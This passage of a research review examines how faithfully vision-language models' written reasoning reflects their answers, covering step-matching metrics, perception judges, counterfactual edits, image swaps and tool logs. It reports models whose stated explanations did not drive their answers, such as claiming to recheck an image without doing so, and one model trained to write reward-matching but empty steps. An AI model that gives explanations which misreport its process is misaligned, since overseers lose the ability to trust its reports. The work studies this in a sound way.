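F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2M / (W + R)

Match F1 is the average of F1 over all questions. Suppose a model writes five steps and all five match a ten-step reference. Precision is 5/5, or 1, and recall is 5/10, or 0.5. F1 is then 10/15, or 0.67.

A second score takes the order of the steps into account. If L is the largest number of matched steps that appear in the same relative order in both lists, then

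ordered F1 = F1 × (0.7 + 0.3 × L/M)

If one of the five steps is out of place, L is 4 and the score falls from 0.67 to 0.63. If all five are in reverse order, L is 1 and the score is still 0.51.

### Results for 20 models

Barrios and Jin tested 16 open models and four commercial ones, the latter all from 2025. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Accuracy | Steps written | Precision | Recall | Match F1 | Ordered F1 |
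| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 58.0% | 5.29 | 0.925 | 0.479 | 0.612 | 0.539 |
| GPT-5-mini | 55.6% | 7.57 | 0.978 | 0.669 | 0.773 | 0.670 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.0% | 17.10 | 0.701 | 0.765 | 0.673 | 0.579 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.7% | 7.37 | 0.827 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.572 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 49.2% | 10.56 | 0.819 | 0.704 | 0.718 | 0.617 |
| Gemma3-4B | 28.7% | 5.72 | 0.878 | 0.506 | 0.618 | 0.547 |
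| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 24.7% | 3.94 | 0.961 | 0.370 | 0.512 | 0.459 |

GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, but GPT-5-mini scored much higher on the reasoning steps. Even Gemma3-4B had a slightly higher Match F1 than GPT-5, with half its accuracy. Barrios and Jin conclude that accuracy and reasoning quality diverge.

### Cherry-picking or short answers

Precision was higher than recall for 19 of the 20 models. Barrios and Jin call this "cherry-picking", meaning that models state a few safe steps and leave out the rest of the reasoning. They suspect that training does not encourage transparent reasoning.

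A simpler explanation for precision exceeding recall is that the models wrote short lists of steps. On any question with at least one match, precision divided by recall equals the number of steps in the reference divided by the number the model wrote, so precision is higher exactly when the model writes fewer steps than the reference contains. The 19 models with higher precision averaged between 1.3 and 10.6 steps, compared with 11.6 in the references. The exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 17.1.

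Length also accounts for most of the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. When W is smaller than R, F1 can't exceed 2W / (W + R). Their average step counts limit GPT-5 to about 0.63 and GPT-5-mini to about 0.79, and they scored 0.612 and 0.773. These limits are approximate because they're calculated from averages, and LLaVA-v1.6-7B slightly exceeded its own. Qwen3-VL-32B wrote enough steps to reach about 0.95 but scored 0.718, so brevity doesn't explain every low score.

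The prompts encouraged this difference in length. The reference writers' prompt gave 15 to 20 items as typical, while the tested models' prompt called for enough steps to make the answer evident "without filler". The published method also has no rule for dropping a step that only one of the four writers produced, so a reference is closer to four explanations combined than to the steps they share. Some reference steps, such as "Return the numeric value", are hardly reasoning. Another checks that a count matches the expected answer, which only a writer who had seen the answer could do.

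Barrios and Jin argue that the omissions are real, citing Gemini 2.5 Flash's recall of 0.765 as evidence that high recall is achievable. But Gemini reached that recall by writing many more steps than the other models, and about 30% of its steps matched no reference step.

One of their examples of cherry-picking is a problem about the shaded areas of three squares. Qwen3-VL-32B works out that each shaded area is a quarter of its square and correctly concludes that all three are equal. It leaves out how the areas follow from the midpoints of the sides, but its six steps are still a usable solution. They score only 0.32 because the reference has 31 steps. Asking every model for the same number of steps would help separate brevity from missing reasoning.

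### Contradictory steps can match

A sentence encoder can rate two sentences as very similar even when they contradict each other. For example, "The dog has four legs" and "The dog has three legs" differ in one word and would probably pass a similarity threshold of 0.35.

CRYSTAL's published examples include false steps that were counted as matching the reference. In one, MiniCPM-v2.6-8B assumes that a triangle with two equal sides is equilateral, brings in an unrelated regular hexagon, and answers 60° instead of 90°. All three of its steps matched, so its precision was perfect. Its F1 was low (0.21) only because the reference had 25 steps.

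In another example, Gemma3-12B misreads values in a chart and gets a precision of 0.75. Barrios and Jin say this score reflects two numerical errors. But the model wrote eight steps and the reference had only six, so at most six could match, and precision would have been 0.75 even if all eight steps were correct.

To check the matching, an annotator who did not see the similarity scores judged whether the two steps in each of 100 pairs meant the same thing.

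| Similarity | Pairs | Program's decision | Annotator disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.35 | 47 | No match | 0 |
| 0.35 to 0.50 | 19 | Match | 6 |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 25 | Match | 9 |
| 0.70 or above | 9 | Match | 1 |

Overall agreement was 84%, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.534. But the annotator rejected 16 of the 53 matches, or 30%. Raising the threshold to 0.50 would hardly help, since the annotator rejected 10 of the 34 pairs above that level. Barrios and Jin say they deliberately included many borderline pairs, which should make agreement lower than in normal use. They also included 33 pairs with a similarity below 0.20, which are easy and raise the overall figure. They don't report how many of the rejected matches were contradictions.

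They also tried four encoders with five thresholds from 0.30 to 0.50. Changing the threshold moved Match F1 by only 2 to 3 points. The encoder they chose averaged 0.520, compared with 0.471 to 0.479 for the others, and the ranking of models was the same in all 20 combinations. They treat this stability as indirect evidence that the matching agrees with human judgment. But a model writes the same number of steps whichever encoder scores them, so a ranking that depends largely on length would be stable too.

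The order scores are also hard to interpret. No model with a Match F1 above 0.66 kept more than 60% of its matched steps in the reference order, and Barrios and Jin conclude that models fail to organise their reasoning. GPT-5-mini matched about seven steps per question and kept 56% of them in order. Seven steps in random order would average 50% (this calculation is not in the paper). GPT-5-mini seems unlikely to write its reasoning in nearly random order. Many reference steps are separate observations that can come in any order, such as the colour, shape and position of a stop sign, and wrong matches would scramble the order further.

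### A training reward based on the steps

Barrios and Jin also used step matching to train models. Their Causal Process Reward is

- 0.65 + 0.35 × F1 if the answer is correct
- 0.3 × 0.35 × F1 if the answer is wrong

A correct guess with no matching steps therefore earns 0.65, and a wrong answer with perfect steps earns about 0.1. During training, F1 is computed from shared words, which is faster than using a sentence encoder.

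After this training, InternVL3.5-4B's accuracy rose from 37.6% to 45.8%. Its Match F1 rose from 0.432 to 0.833, higher than that of any of the 20 models in the main comparison, and its average number of steps rose from 3.75 to 9.49. Some of the gain may come from learning the length and style of the references, because the same four models wrote the training references.

A step can match the reference without giving a result, as one geometry problem shows. Before training with this reward, Qwen2.5-VL-3B calculated each dimension of a rectangle and correctly gave its area as 200. After training, it wrote steps such as "Identify the radius of the circle" without giving the radius, and answered 100. All six of its steps still matched the reference. The reward is called "causal" because of how its formula combines answers and steps, and the training doesn't test whether the steps caused the answer.

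### Checking visual claims without a reference

Reference steps aren't necessary for checking whether a model describes the image correctly. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, had a judge model describe the image in detail, then label each sentence of another model's written reasoning as perception or inference. "The dog is brown" is perception, and "so this is not the black dog" is inference. The judge then decided whether each perception sentence was true of the image. The score is

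unfaithful perception rate = false perception sentences / all perception sentences

This is a measure of perceptual faithfulness, and a model doesn't lose points for being brief.

The researchers tested four models with 7 billion parameters, all made by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason at length. Claude 4 Sonnet was the judge. The table shows the results on MMVP, a set of 300 questions about visual details.

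| Model | Unfaithful perception rate | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLThinker | 11.8% | 50.7% |
| ThinkLite-VL | 8.4% | 35.0% |
| Ocean-R1 | 8.2% | 41.3% |
| MM-Eureka | 6.9% | 30.7% |

The most accurate of the four models had the highest rate of false visual claims, and the least accurate had the lowest. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result shows that a more accurate model can have a higher rate of false claims. The rate also depends on the benchmark. ThinkLite-VL's rate was 13.4% on perception questions from MMEvalPro and 22.0% on HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and invented content.

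The rate counts every perception sentence equally, so several true remarks about the background can outweigh one false claim that decides the answer. ThinkLite-VL got 65% of the MMVP questions wrong, but the judge marked only 8.4% of its perception sentences as false. In another sample, its reasoning contained about three perception sentences per question. If that holds for MMVP, at most about 28% of its explanations contained a sentence marked as false, so on more than a third of the questions the answer was wrong although the judge found no false visual claim. The model may have drawn wrong conclusions from true observations, or the judge may have missed errors.

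To validate the judges, two of the researchers labelled ThinkLite-VL's reasoning on 300 questions. For each explanation, they counted the perception sentences and how many of those were false, then measured how well their counts correlated with the judges' counts.

| Judge model | Perception sentences | False perception sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.94 | 0.66 |
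| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.54 | 0.45 |

Uppaal and colleagues consider values above 0.6 acceptable, but on the science questions alone, Claude 4 Sonnet's agreement on false sentences was 0.56. Comparing counts is also a lenient test, because a judge can find the right number of false sentences while picking the wrong ones.

The researchers then tried to repair the reasoning. A detector model looked for the first false perception sentence, and the tested model rewrote it, with up to three attempts. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the detector, ThinkLite-VL's rate on MMVP fell from 8.4% to 1.7%, and its accuracy rose from 35.0% to 39.7%. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the detector, the rate fell almost as far, to 2.1%, but accuracy dropped to 32.0%, so better descriptions of the image didn't reliably lead to better answers.

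### Checking objects and differences

Li and colleagues measured perceptual faithfulness with vision networks instead of a judge model. A helper model lists the objects mentioned in each step. One network estimates whether each object is in the picture, and another tries to locate it. The combined confidence is

c = 0.7 × existence confidence + 0.3 × location confidence

An object scores 1 if c is above 0.6, 0 if c is below 0.4, and c otherwise. Each step's score is the average of its object scores, and the final score is the average of the step scores.

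With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, three open models averaged 46% to 48% across four benchmarks. This seems far worse than the false-claim rates that Uppaal and colleagues found, but the models didn't necessarily invent half of the objects, because the vision networks may miss things that are there. People confirmed that the helper model listed objects with 99.42% precision, but Li and colleagues did no large-scale human check of the faithfulness scores.

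The method can also miss false descriptions, because it mainly checks whether objects exist. In Li and colleagues' example, a bicycle wrongly described as yellow would pass because the picture does contain a bicycle. Their remedy lets a model consult the same two vision networks while it reasons, which raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average from 48.2% to 58.9%. Some gain is unsurprising, since the same networks help write the steps and then grade them.

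Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SPD-Faith Bench*, chose a task in which true remarks about the background don't help. Models compare 3,000 pairs of photographs that are identical except for one to five edits, such as a recoloured, removed or moved object. For the 1,000 pairs with several edits, the researchers first ask how many differences there are. They then repeat the model's number back to it and ask for descriptions, and GPT-4o judges which descriptions match real edits. If m is the true number of differences and n the model's number, the score for the first question is

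difference sensitivity = 1 − |n − m| / m, or 0 if this is negative

GLM-4.5V did best of the 12 models, with a sensitivity of 92.5%, but only 58.3% of its descriptions matched. Lv and colleagues call this kind of gap "seeing but lying". However, sensitivity depends only on the number of differences a model reports. Based on the published shares of pairs with two and three differences, always answering "three" would score between 69% and 77% without looking at the images. GPT-4o scored 82.0%, and Claude 4.5 Haiku 64.5%. Repeating the number back to a model may also push it to invent differences to fill the list. The gap could therefore come from poor perception and a good guess at the number, rather than from a mismatch between what the model detects and what it writes.

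In a separate test, the researchers showed models pairs of pictures that differed by one edit and asked both whether the pictures were the same and whether they were different. Claude 4.5 Haiku contradicted itself on 16.5% of the easy pairs and 37.5% of the hard ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's contradictions fell from 23.0% on the easy pairs to 12.2% on the hard ones, but mainly because it missed the differences and called 90.1% of the hard pairs the same.

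### Tree-shaped reasoning

A list of steps doesn't show which observations support which conclusion. *RPTS* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) therefore scores reasoning as a tree. Its benchmark, RPTS-Eval, has 390 items, each with images and text clues, and a model must agree or disagree with a statement about them. GPT-4 rewrites the model's reasoning as steps that lead from premises to a conclusion. The clues are the leaves of the tree, and each step has a height h, the length of the longest path from it down to a leaf.

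Each step gets a score from 0 to 1. For a conclusion drawn directly from an image, the score is its similarity to the annotated truth. For other steps, GPT-4 judges whether the conclusion follows from the premises. The tree score is the weighted average, with

weight = 0.9^|h − 1|

Steps that start from the clues therefore count most. Suppose a model misreads a picture, scoring 0.2, and then draws a logical conclusion from the mistake, scoring 1. The tree score is (0.2 + 0.9) / 1.9, or 0.58.

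Wang and Zhang did not count a correct answer toward accuracy if its tree score was below 0.5. In English, LLaVA-Next-7B's accuracy fell from 62% to 32%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 86% to 84%. The invented example would pass this filter despite the misread picture. Separate averages for image and text steps help locate such mistakes. GPT-4o averaged 0.72 on conclusions from images and 0.88 on conclusions from text, and every other model also did worse on images.

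The tree score has the opposite weakness to Match F1 because it does not penalize missing steps. Some open models kept fairly high scores by repeating the same sound inference without reaching the required conclusion. On 200 instances, GPT-4's scores differed from human scores by an average of 0.095, compared with 0.231 for the worst of the five candidate judges.

### How well models spot flawed reasoning

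Many of these grades depend on a model's ability to recognise a bad step. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this ability directly in *MMErroR*. They had GPT-5 insert one error into each of 10,000 pieces of step-by-step reasoning about images. Human experts then kept 1,997 in which the error was clear and the rest made sense. The errors are of four types: misreading the image, misusing outside knowledge, misunderstanding the question and faulty logic.

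When told that there was an error and asked for its type, Gemini 3 Pro scored 66.65%, the highest of the 12 models. Human experts scored between 76% and 90%, and random choice gave 23%. When "no error" was also an option, scores fell from 66.65% to 61.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 64.3% to 58.5% for GPT-5.2, and from 61.0% to 55.2% for Claude Opus 4.5.

Marking steps as true or false is easier than naming the type of error, so these scores probably understate how often models notice that something is wrong. But all the reasoning in the benchmark contains an error, so the results don't show how often a model would reject correct reasoning. That rate matters when most steps are correct. Suppose 10% of visual claims are false, and a judge rejects 80% of those but also 5% of the true ones. Out of 1,000 claims, it would reject 80 false ones and 45 true ones, so more than a third of its rejections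 would be mistakes.

Shi and colleagues also found that models were better at answering the original question when they had diagnosed the error correctly. A judge is therefore likely to be least reliable on questions it can't answer itself.

### True steps that did not produce the answer

Even a perfect judge could establish only that the written steps resemble a good solution, describe the image correctly and follow from one another, not that they produced the answer. This limit is especially clear in CRYSTAL, whose prompt tells the model to analyse the image silently and "NOT reveal internal reasoning", then return a list of steps. The graded steps are therefore a justification written on request, and any hidden reasoning is not scored.

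Li and colleagues hypothesize that reasoning faithful to the image also tends to be faithful to the model's decision process. They did not test this, and they accept that either property can occur without the other. A test would have to check whether changing the steps changes the answer.

If a model answered the brown dog question from its prior, all these methods could still give top marks to an explanation that described the visible legs. The faithful explanation, "Dogs have four legs", would probably miss most of the steps in a CRYSTAL reference and get a lower score.

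## Altering the reasoning midway: See2Think and related experiments

A tester can check whether a model's written steps led to its answer by changing one step, letting the model continue, and seeing whether the answer changes. Suppose a model looking at the brown dog has written "I can see four legs", and the tester changes "four" to "three" before it answers. If the model now answers "three", the sentence can affect the answer. If it still answers "four", the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the sentence or may have checked it against the photograph and rejected it.

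Testers can do the same with visual steps. Some recent models crop, enlarge or mark the image as they reason, and add the resulting picture to their context alongside the text. A tester can replace a crop of the dog's legs with a crop of the lawn.

### Wrong crops that hardly mattered

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, altered both kinds of step in two open models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. When one of these models asks to zoom in on a region, a program cuts that region out of the original image and adds it to the context. Let T be the written steps and V the crops, and let A be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

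textual effect = E[A | do(T), V] − E[A | T, V]

visual effect = E[A | T, do(V)] − E[A | T, V]

where E is the average over all questions and "do" marks the part that the tester altered. To alter the text, GPT-4o inserted a mistake that supported one of the wrong options, such as a different colour for the object in question. To alter the crops, a program moved and resized them so that they barely overlapped the original region.

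The questions came from V* Bench, which covers small objects in large photographs, and HR-Bench, which uses 4K and 8K images. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Benchmark | Text altered | Crops altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepEyes | V* Bench | −13.09 | −1.05 |
| DeepEyes | HR-Bench 4K | −13.25 | −0.75 |
| DeepEyes | HR-Bench 8K | −9.00 | +0.12 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | V* Bench | −8.20 | −1.64 |
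| Pixel-Reasoner | HR-Bench 4K | −4.51 | −0.14 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | HR-Bench 8K | −3.16 | −0.55 |

None of the six visual effects is statistically significant. Replacing the crops with random noise, or masking the relevant object inside them, also made little difference. Yet many of the crops contained useful evidence. On V* Bench, GPT-4o could answer 59% of the questions from DeepEyes's crops alone, but replacing those crops reduced DeepEyes's correct answers by a net of only two out of 191.

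The comparison between text and crops is uneven, though, because the altered text supported a wrong option, whereas a crop of the wrong region doesn't support any option. The original image and the unaltered text also stayed in the context, and that text may already have named the object's colour. The experiment therefore shows that the models could do without their crops on these questions, but not that they would ignore a crop that contradicted the right answer.

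Liu and colleagues blame the training, which rewarded the models for including crops without checking what the crops showed. They trained a model of their own with an extra reward:

reward = accuracy + format + 0.5 × s × m

Here s is 1 if another model can answer the question from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. The factor m is larger when the crops are smaller than in the model's other attempts at the same question. Without m, the model learned to select the entire image as its crop, usually twice. With both factors, 76% of its V* Bench crops were sufficient for an answer, compared with 41% for Pixel-Reasoner. The model's dependence on the crops grew much less than their quality did. With wrong crops, it now answered seven fewer questions correctly on V* Bench, and the average effects on HR-Bench were still not significant.

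Accuracy is also a coarse measure, since a crop can make a model more confident without changing its answer. *When Should a VLM Look?* (2026) measures the probability the model assigns to the correct option before the crop, after the real crop, and after a random crop. If the probability were, hypothetically, 0.60 before the crop, 0.62 after a random crop and 0.90 after the real one, the model would have gained from what the real crop showed, not just from receiving a crop.

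### See2Think

*See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in some tasks. The benchmark has 1,200 problems, 100 in each of 12 categories. Six categories use flat diagrams and puzzles, including geometry and chemistry problems. Two use computer-drawn 3D scenes from CLEVR and a related benchmark, and four use realistic scenes, including robot tasks and intuitive physics.

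The researchers first removed problems that a model could solve from a description. One model saw the image and the question and wrote a detailed caption without answering the question. A second model then tried the question five times with only the caption, and the researchers dropped any problem it got right at least three times. This is stricter than leaving the image out, because the caption contains visual information. Chance still affects which problems remain, since a problem that the second model could solve 40% of the time would be kept about two times in three.

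Each model then worked under four conditions:

- **Text only:** it reasons in words about the original image.
- **Planned action:** it can also specify a visual action, such as "highlight this object", but nothing is drawn.
- **Drawn action:** an image editor carries out the action and returns the new picture, and the model continues from there.
- **Corrupted drawing:** the editor returns a natural-looking picture with something important to the problem changed. The model isn't told.

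Yan and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, o3, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B. The table averages their published results over the four models.

| Problems | Text only | Planned action | Drawn action | Corrupted drawing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagrams and puzzles | 47.5% | 44.5% | 43.0% | 42.9% |
| 3D scenes | 63.4% | 64.9% | 63.6% | 50.0% |
| Realistic scenes | 39.1% | 38.9% | 38.8% | 38.4% |

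In the 3D scenes, drawing was no better than reasoning in words, but corrupting the drawings lowered accuracy by almost 14 points. A visual step can therefore strongly affect the answer without improving accuracy. In the other two groups, corruption barely changed average accuracy.

Accuracy can stay the same even when answers change, because the changes can cancel out or replace one wrong answer with another. Yan and colleagues found that between 32.7% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) and 54.2% (Qwen3-VL-32B) of answers differed in meaning between the drawn and corrupted conditions. But the corrupted condition was a separate run, and models often answer differently when they repeat a problem. Without the rate of change between two ordinary runs, we can't tell how many answers changed because of the corruption.

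### Action, drawing and use

See2Think also tries to find where a visual step goes wrong. For each run with drawn actions, GPT-5.4 picked the most important visual step and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of three questions: whether the action was relevant to the problem, whether the drawing matched the requested action, and whether the later reasoning used what the drawing showed.

The models averaged 0.96 to 0.99 for relevance, but only 0.59 to 0.63 for the drawing. They usually chose a sensible action, but the editor often carried it out badly. The "drawn action" condition therefore already contained many faulty pictures, which may explain why drawing helped so little. Scores for use ranged from 0.69 to 0.87, and Qwen3-VL-32B, which had the highest, also had the lowest accuracy.

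The score for use comes from reading the explanation, and the corrupted runs can be used to check it. If the score measures real dependence, corruption should lower accuracy more where the score is higher. This held in the 3D scenes, where accuracy fell by 3.5 points for runs that had originally scored 0 for use, 10.3 points for those that had scored 0.5, and 15.5 points for those that had scored 1. On the diagrams, runs with a score of 1 lost only 1.1 points. An explanation that appears to rely on a drawing is therefore fair evidence of dependence in the 3D scenes but poor evidence on the diagrams.

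Some of this could be due to flaws in the corrupted pictures. The researchers inspected 120 of them on five criteria, such as whether the change was relevant and whether the picture looked plausible. Only 68 met all five. On those 68 problems, corruption reduced the number of correct answers from 29 to 23. On the 94 whose pictures failed at most one criterion, the number fell from 39 to 36. These samples are small, but they suggest that the full results understate the effect of well-made corruptions.

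### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in their models, tasks and corruptions, so no single comparison settles the matter.

The choice of models can't be the whole explanation, because See2Think's four models were sensitive to corruption in 3D scenes but barely sensitive elsewhere. The drop in 3D scenes also wasn't limited to commercial systems. Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, lost 17 points. Training still matters somewhat, as Liu and colleagues' own model shows.

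Differences between the tasks probably explain more. In V* Bench, the model has to find one small object, which may already be visible in the original image. Yan and colleagues suggest that flat diagrams likewise already show most of what a model needs. In a crowded 3D scene, a question may require the model to find one object, then those to its left, then count the ones of a certain colour. Marks on the picture can record the result of one step for use in the next. Scores in some See2Think categories were also too low to drop much. On robot manipulation, no model scored above 4% in any condition.

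The type of corruption probably matters most. Liu and colleagues mainly removed evidence, while Yan and colleagues supplied false evidence. In one 3D example, misplaced marks changed o3's count from two to five. A crop of the lawn would give a model no reason to change its count of the dog's legs, but a crop showing a fifth leg would. Testing both kinds of corruption on the same models and questions would distinguish between these explanations.

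### Swapping the image after reasoning has begun

A tester can also leave the reasoning alone and change the image beneath it. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, did this to test a phrase that reasoning models often write, "let me check the figure again". (They are not the group behind MMErroR.)

One experiment uses 800 pairs of similar images with different correct answers, based on questions from four mathematics and college-level benchmarks. In one pair, an angle is 60° in one diagram and 50° in the other. The model first reasons about one image. The tester then replaces the image, adds a sentence announcing another look at the figure, and lets the model continue. The model reprocesses the whole context with the new image, so the only information left about the old image is what the model wrote about it.

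The largest model, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, scored 88.8% under ordinary conditions and 34.1% after a swap. The paper is inconsistent about which image of each pair the 88.8% belongs to, but the model scored at least 84.4% on both. The score of the version without special reasoning training fell less, from 81.1% to 61.3%. The same pattern held in the other model families.

The text before the swap often includes a finished answer that the model could repeat, but this doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy. When the researchers kept only the first quarter of the reasoning, the large model's accuracy still fell to 67.5%. Even when they replaced the image with an unrelated one, the model detected the swap in only 35.6% of cases.

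The model could use the new image if the request came from somewhere else. When the tester ended the model's response and a user message asked it to check the image again, accuracy recovered to 85.4%. The image and the earlier reasoning were the same as before. Shi and colleagues tried several variations to find out what made the difference:

| What followed the original reasoning | Accuracy of Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking |
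| --- | --- |
| The model's own promise to check | 34.1% |
| Markers for a new user turn, with no message | 37.9% |
| An alarming notice of an image mismatch, inside the model's response | 47.8% |
| A user message asking for another check | 85.4% |

Neither the turn markers nor an unusual warning was enough alone. The researchers also found that the model's attention to the image rose about twice as much after a user's request as after its own promise. In a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, doubling the attention weights on the image raised accuracy after a swap from 36.6% to 54.8%. This supports their view that too little attention to the image causes part of the failure. (Another approach is to keep the image and block later steps from accessing its tokens.)

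Given these results, a model's statement that "I checked the picture again" is weak evidence that it did. The results are less informative about the model's first look, because the test detects whether the model later sticks to its original reasoning. That reasoning may still have described the first image accurately and produced the answer.

The test requires control over the middle of a model's response, which commercial interfaces don't allow. Shi and colleagues could therefore test Gemini 3 Flash only on the version with a user message, where it scored 86.1%, close to its usual 88.5%.

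### False reasoning in the model's own voice

Zhao and colleagues tested five models trained by reinforcement learning, all based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on simple questions about counts and positions. In one condition, they placed a false caption before the question. In another, they wrote the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. For a picture of a lamp above a table, the planted text might say that the lamp is not above the table.

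Both kinds of text lowered accuracy. Two of the models, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, gave the correct option a probability close to zero after the false reasoning. Adding "but I think" to the end of the planted text recovered much of the lost accuracy, so the models could still reach the right answer.

Removing the reasoning had a much smaller effect than falsifying it. The researchers inserted a line that ended the reasoning before it began, and compared accuracy with normal runs in 25 combinations of model and benchmark. Accuracy changed by between -2.3 and +6.2 points. So these models hardly needed their reasoning to answer, yet false reasoning could mislead them badly. A tester who used only one of these methods would conclude either that the steps had no real role, from deleting them, or that they controlled the answer, from falsifying them.

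Some models gave the right answer despite the false start, but their reasoning often still supported the wrong one. The models that kept the highest accuracy were also the most inconsistent in this way. Zhao and colleagues call this a lack of faithfulness. They define faithfulness as agreement between the reasoning and the answer, so a model that follows false reasoning to a wrong answer counts as faithful. They acknowledge that this definition is weaker than the usual one.

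Four commercial models, including o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost less accuracy and were more consistent. They sometimes pointed out that the supplied text was misleading. The researchers couldn't write directly into these models' reasoning, so they put the false text in the prompt and told the models to start from it. The image-swap experiments show that it can matter a lot whether text comes from the user or the model, so this difference in procedure may explain part of the commercial models' advantage.

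### Whether an edited trace is a fair test

The main objection to all these experiments is that a model would never produce the altered trace itself. A model that sees a lamp above a table doesn't normally write that the lamp isn't there, and images don't normally change in the middle of a response. The model's behaviour then may be weak evidence of how it normally reaches an answer.

In the image-swap test, the model wrote all the reasoning before the swap, and the tester added only the promise to check. Shi and colleagues also swapped images at points where the model had written something like "wait" on its own. In that case, the large reasoning model scored 35.3%, almost the same as with the added sentence. This answers the complaint about the wording, but the swap itself remains unnatural.

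Mistakes that nobody introduced on purpose are better evidence on this point. See2Think's editor often failed to draw what the model had asked for. In 3D scenes where GPT-5.4 scored the drawing 0, drawing the action instead of only planning it changed the answer from right to wrong on 15.7% of problems and from wrong to right on 6.4%. For drawings scored 1, the rates were almost equal, at 8.2% and 8.5%. Bad drawings thus did harm even when they weren't meant to mislead. Problems that got bad drawings may also differ in other ways, so this comparison is less clean than one based on deliberate changes.

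Another approach is to make the strange input familiar through training. Zhao and colleagues trained models on many questions, 40% of which came with an added caption or reasoning prefix, some true and some false. The models became much better at resisting false captions but improved less against false reasoning, so unfamiliarity doesn't seem to be the only reason that a model follows false text in its own reasoning. The results varied a lot between training runs.

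A useful control would be an edit that looks equally odd but doesn't affect the solution. If such edits changed the answer as often as relevant ones, the oddness would be the cause. See2Think's editor has a setting for changing unimportant details, but Yan and colleagues didn't use it in their experiments.

The other part of the objection is that a hidden factor may produce both the trace and the answer. A model might recognise a dog early on, which could lead it both to write "I can see four legs" and to answer "four". Editing the trace solves part of this problem, because the tester decides what the sentence says. If the answer changes to match the edit, the sentence has some influence of its own. But that doesn't prove the sentence was necessary in the original run, where recognising the dog might have been enough. Liu and colleagues therefore call their experiment a diagnostic probe,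 not strict proof of cause.

### What tool logs add

When a model inspects an image with tools, the system can log every file the model opens and every measurement it makes. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) publishes such logs for a benchmark of 161 questions about scientific images. Each model gets tools for running code and viewing images, and tries each question three times. Its score is the share of questions it answers correctly all three times.

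Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59%, but Sonnet made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question. The number of tool calls is therefore a poor predictor of how often a model will be right.

One question asks for the molecular weight of a faint protein spot, number 22, in an image of a gel. The correct range is 40–50 kDa (kilodaltons, a unit of molecular mass). GPT-6 Astra opened the original image and one enlargement, then answered correctly. Sonnet 5.5 enlarged the region, measured the scale and calculated a weight of about 48.7 kDa, which also gave the correct range. Grok 4.7 viewed images 20 times, adding grids and reference lines, and answered 50–70 kDa.

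A log is more reliable evidence of what a model did than the model's explanation. If the explanation describes measuring the spot but the log contains no measurement by a tool, a reader has reason to doubt the explanation. If the explanation includes "check the figure again" and the model does this only through its internal attention, the log doesn't record the check.

The log still doesn't show which of the 20 views affected Grok's answer. Artificial Analysis suggests that Grok read the position of the printed label "22", at about 53 kDa, instead of the spot's position. Grok's final annotations and stated reasons fit this explanation, but could also fit a misreading of the arrow between the label and the spot. A tester could find out by moving the label up the gel, leaving the spot and the arrow's tip in place, and asking Grok again.

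## Editing what an explanation cites: EDCT and chest X-rays

If a model's explanation for answering "four" is that four legs are visible, a tester can check it by removing a leg from the photograph. The answer should then change, or at least the explanation should. CounterCount and similar benchmarks fix their edits in advance, so they may alter something that isn't in the model's explanation. In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) take each edit from the explanation itself. Their method, EDCT, treats the explanation as a prediction of what would happen if the cited feature were different.

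### The four stages

1. **Answer and explanation.** The model answers a question about an image. In the same conversation, it then explains its answer by citing the most important visual feature.
2. **Extraction.** A language model picks out the visual concepts in the explanation. A concept can be an object, such as a car, or an attribute, such as the car's red colour.
3. **Editing.** The language model writes an instruction to alter one concept and leave everything else alone, and an image editor carries it out.
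4. **Scoring.** The tested model gets the edited image with the original question, and gives a new answer and explanation. A judge model compares both with the editing instruction.

The judge gives two scores of 0 or 1. The prediction change score (PCS) is 1 if the new answer is consistent with the edit. The concept consistency score (NCC) is 1 if the new explanation reflects the edit, for instance by citing the new feature or no longer citing the old one. The counterfactual consistency score is

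CCS = PCS × NCC

An explanation that cites several concepts gets the average CCS over the edits, but the 2025 experiments made only one edit per question.

In one published example, a model is asked which sport a picture shows. It answers rugby and cites the oval ball as the crucial indicator. An image editor is then told to replace the ball, which sits on a tee, with a round soccer ball. The model still answers rugby and still says the ball is oval. The CCS is 0. If the editor followed its instruction, the model described a shape that wasn't there, and that shape can't have been essential to its answer. The model may have recognised the sport from something else in the scene and then described a typical rugby ball.

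### Results on 120 questions

The questions came from OK-VQA, a benchmark that requires outside knowledge as well as the image. Ding and colleagues chose 120 questions likely to produce descriptive explanations.

| Model | PCS | NCC | CCS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 0.599 | 0.503 | 0.435 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.605 | 0.622 | 0.504 |
| InternVL3-14B | 0.604 | 0.652 | 0.556 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.658 | 0.626 | 0.559 |
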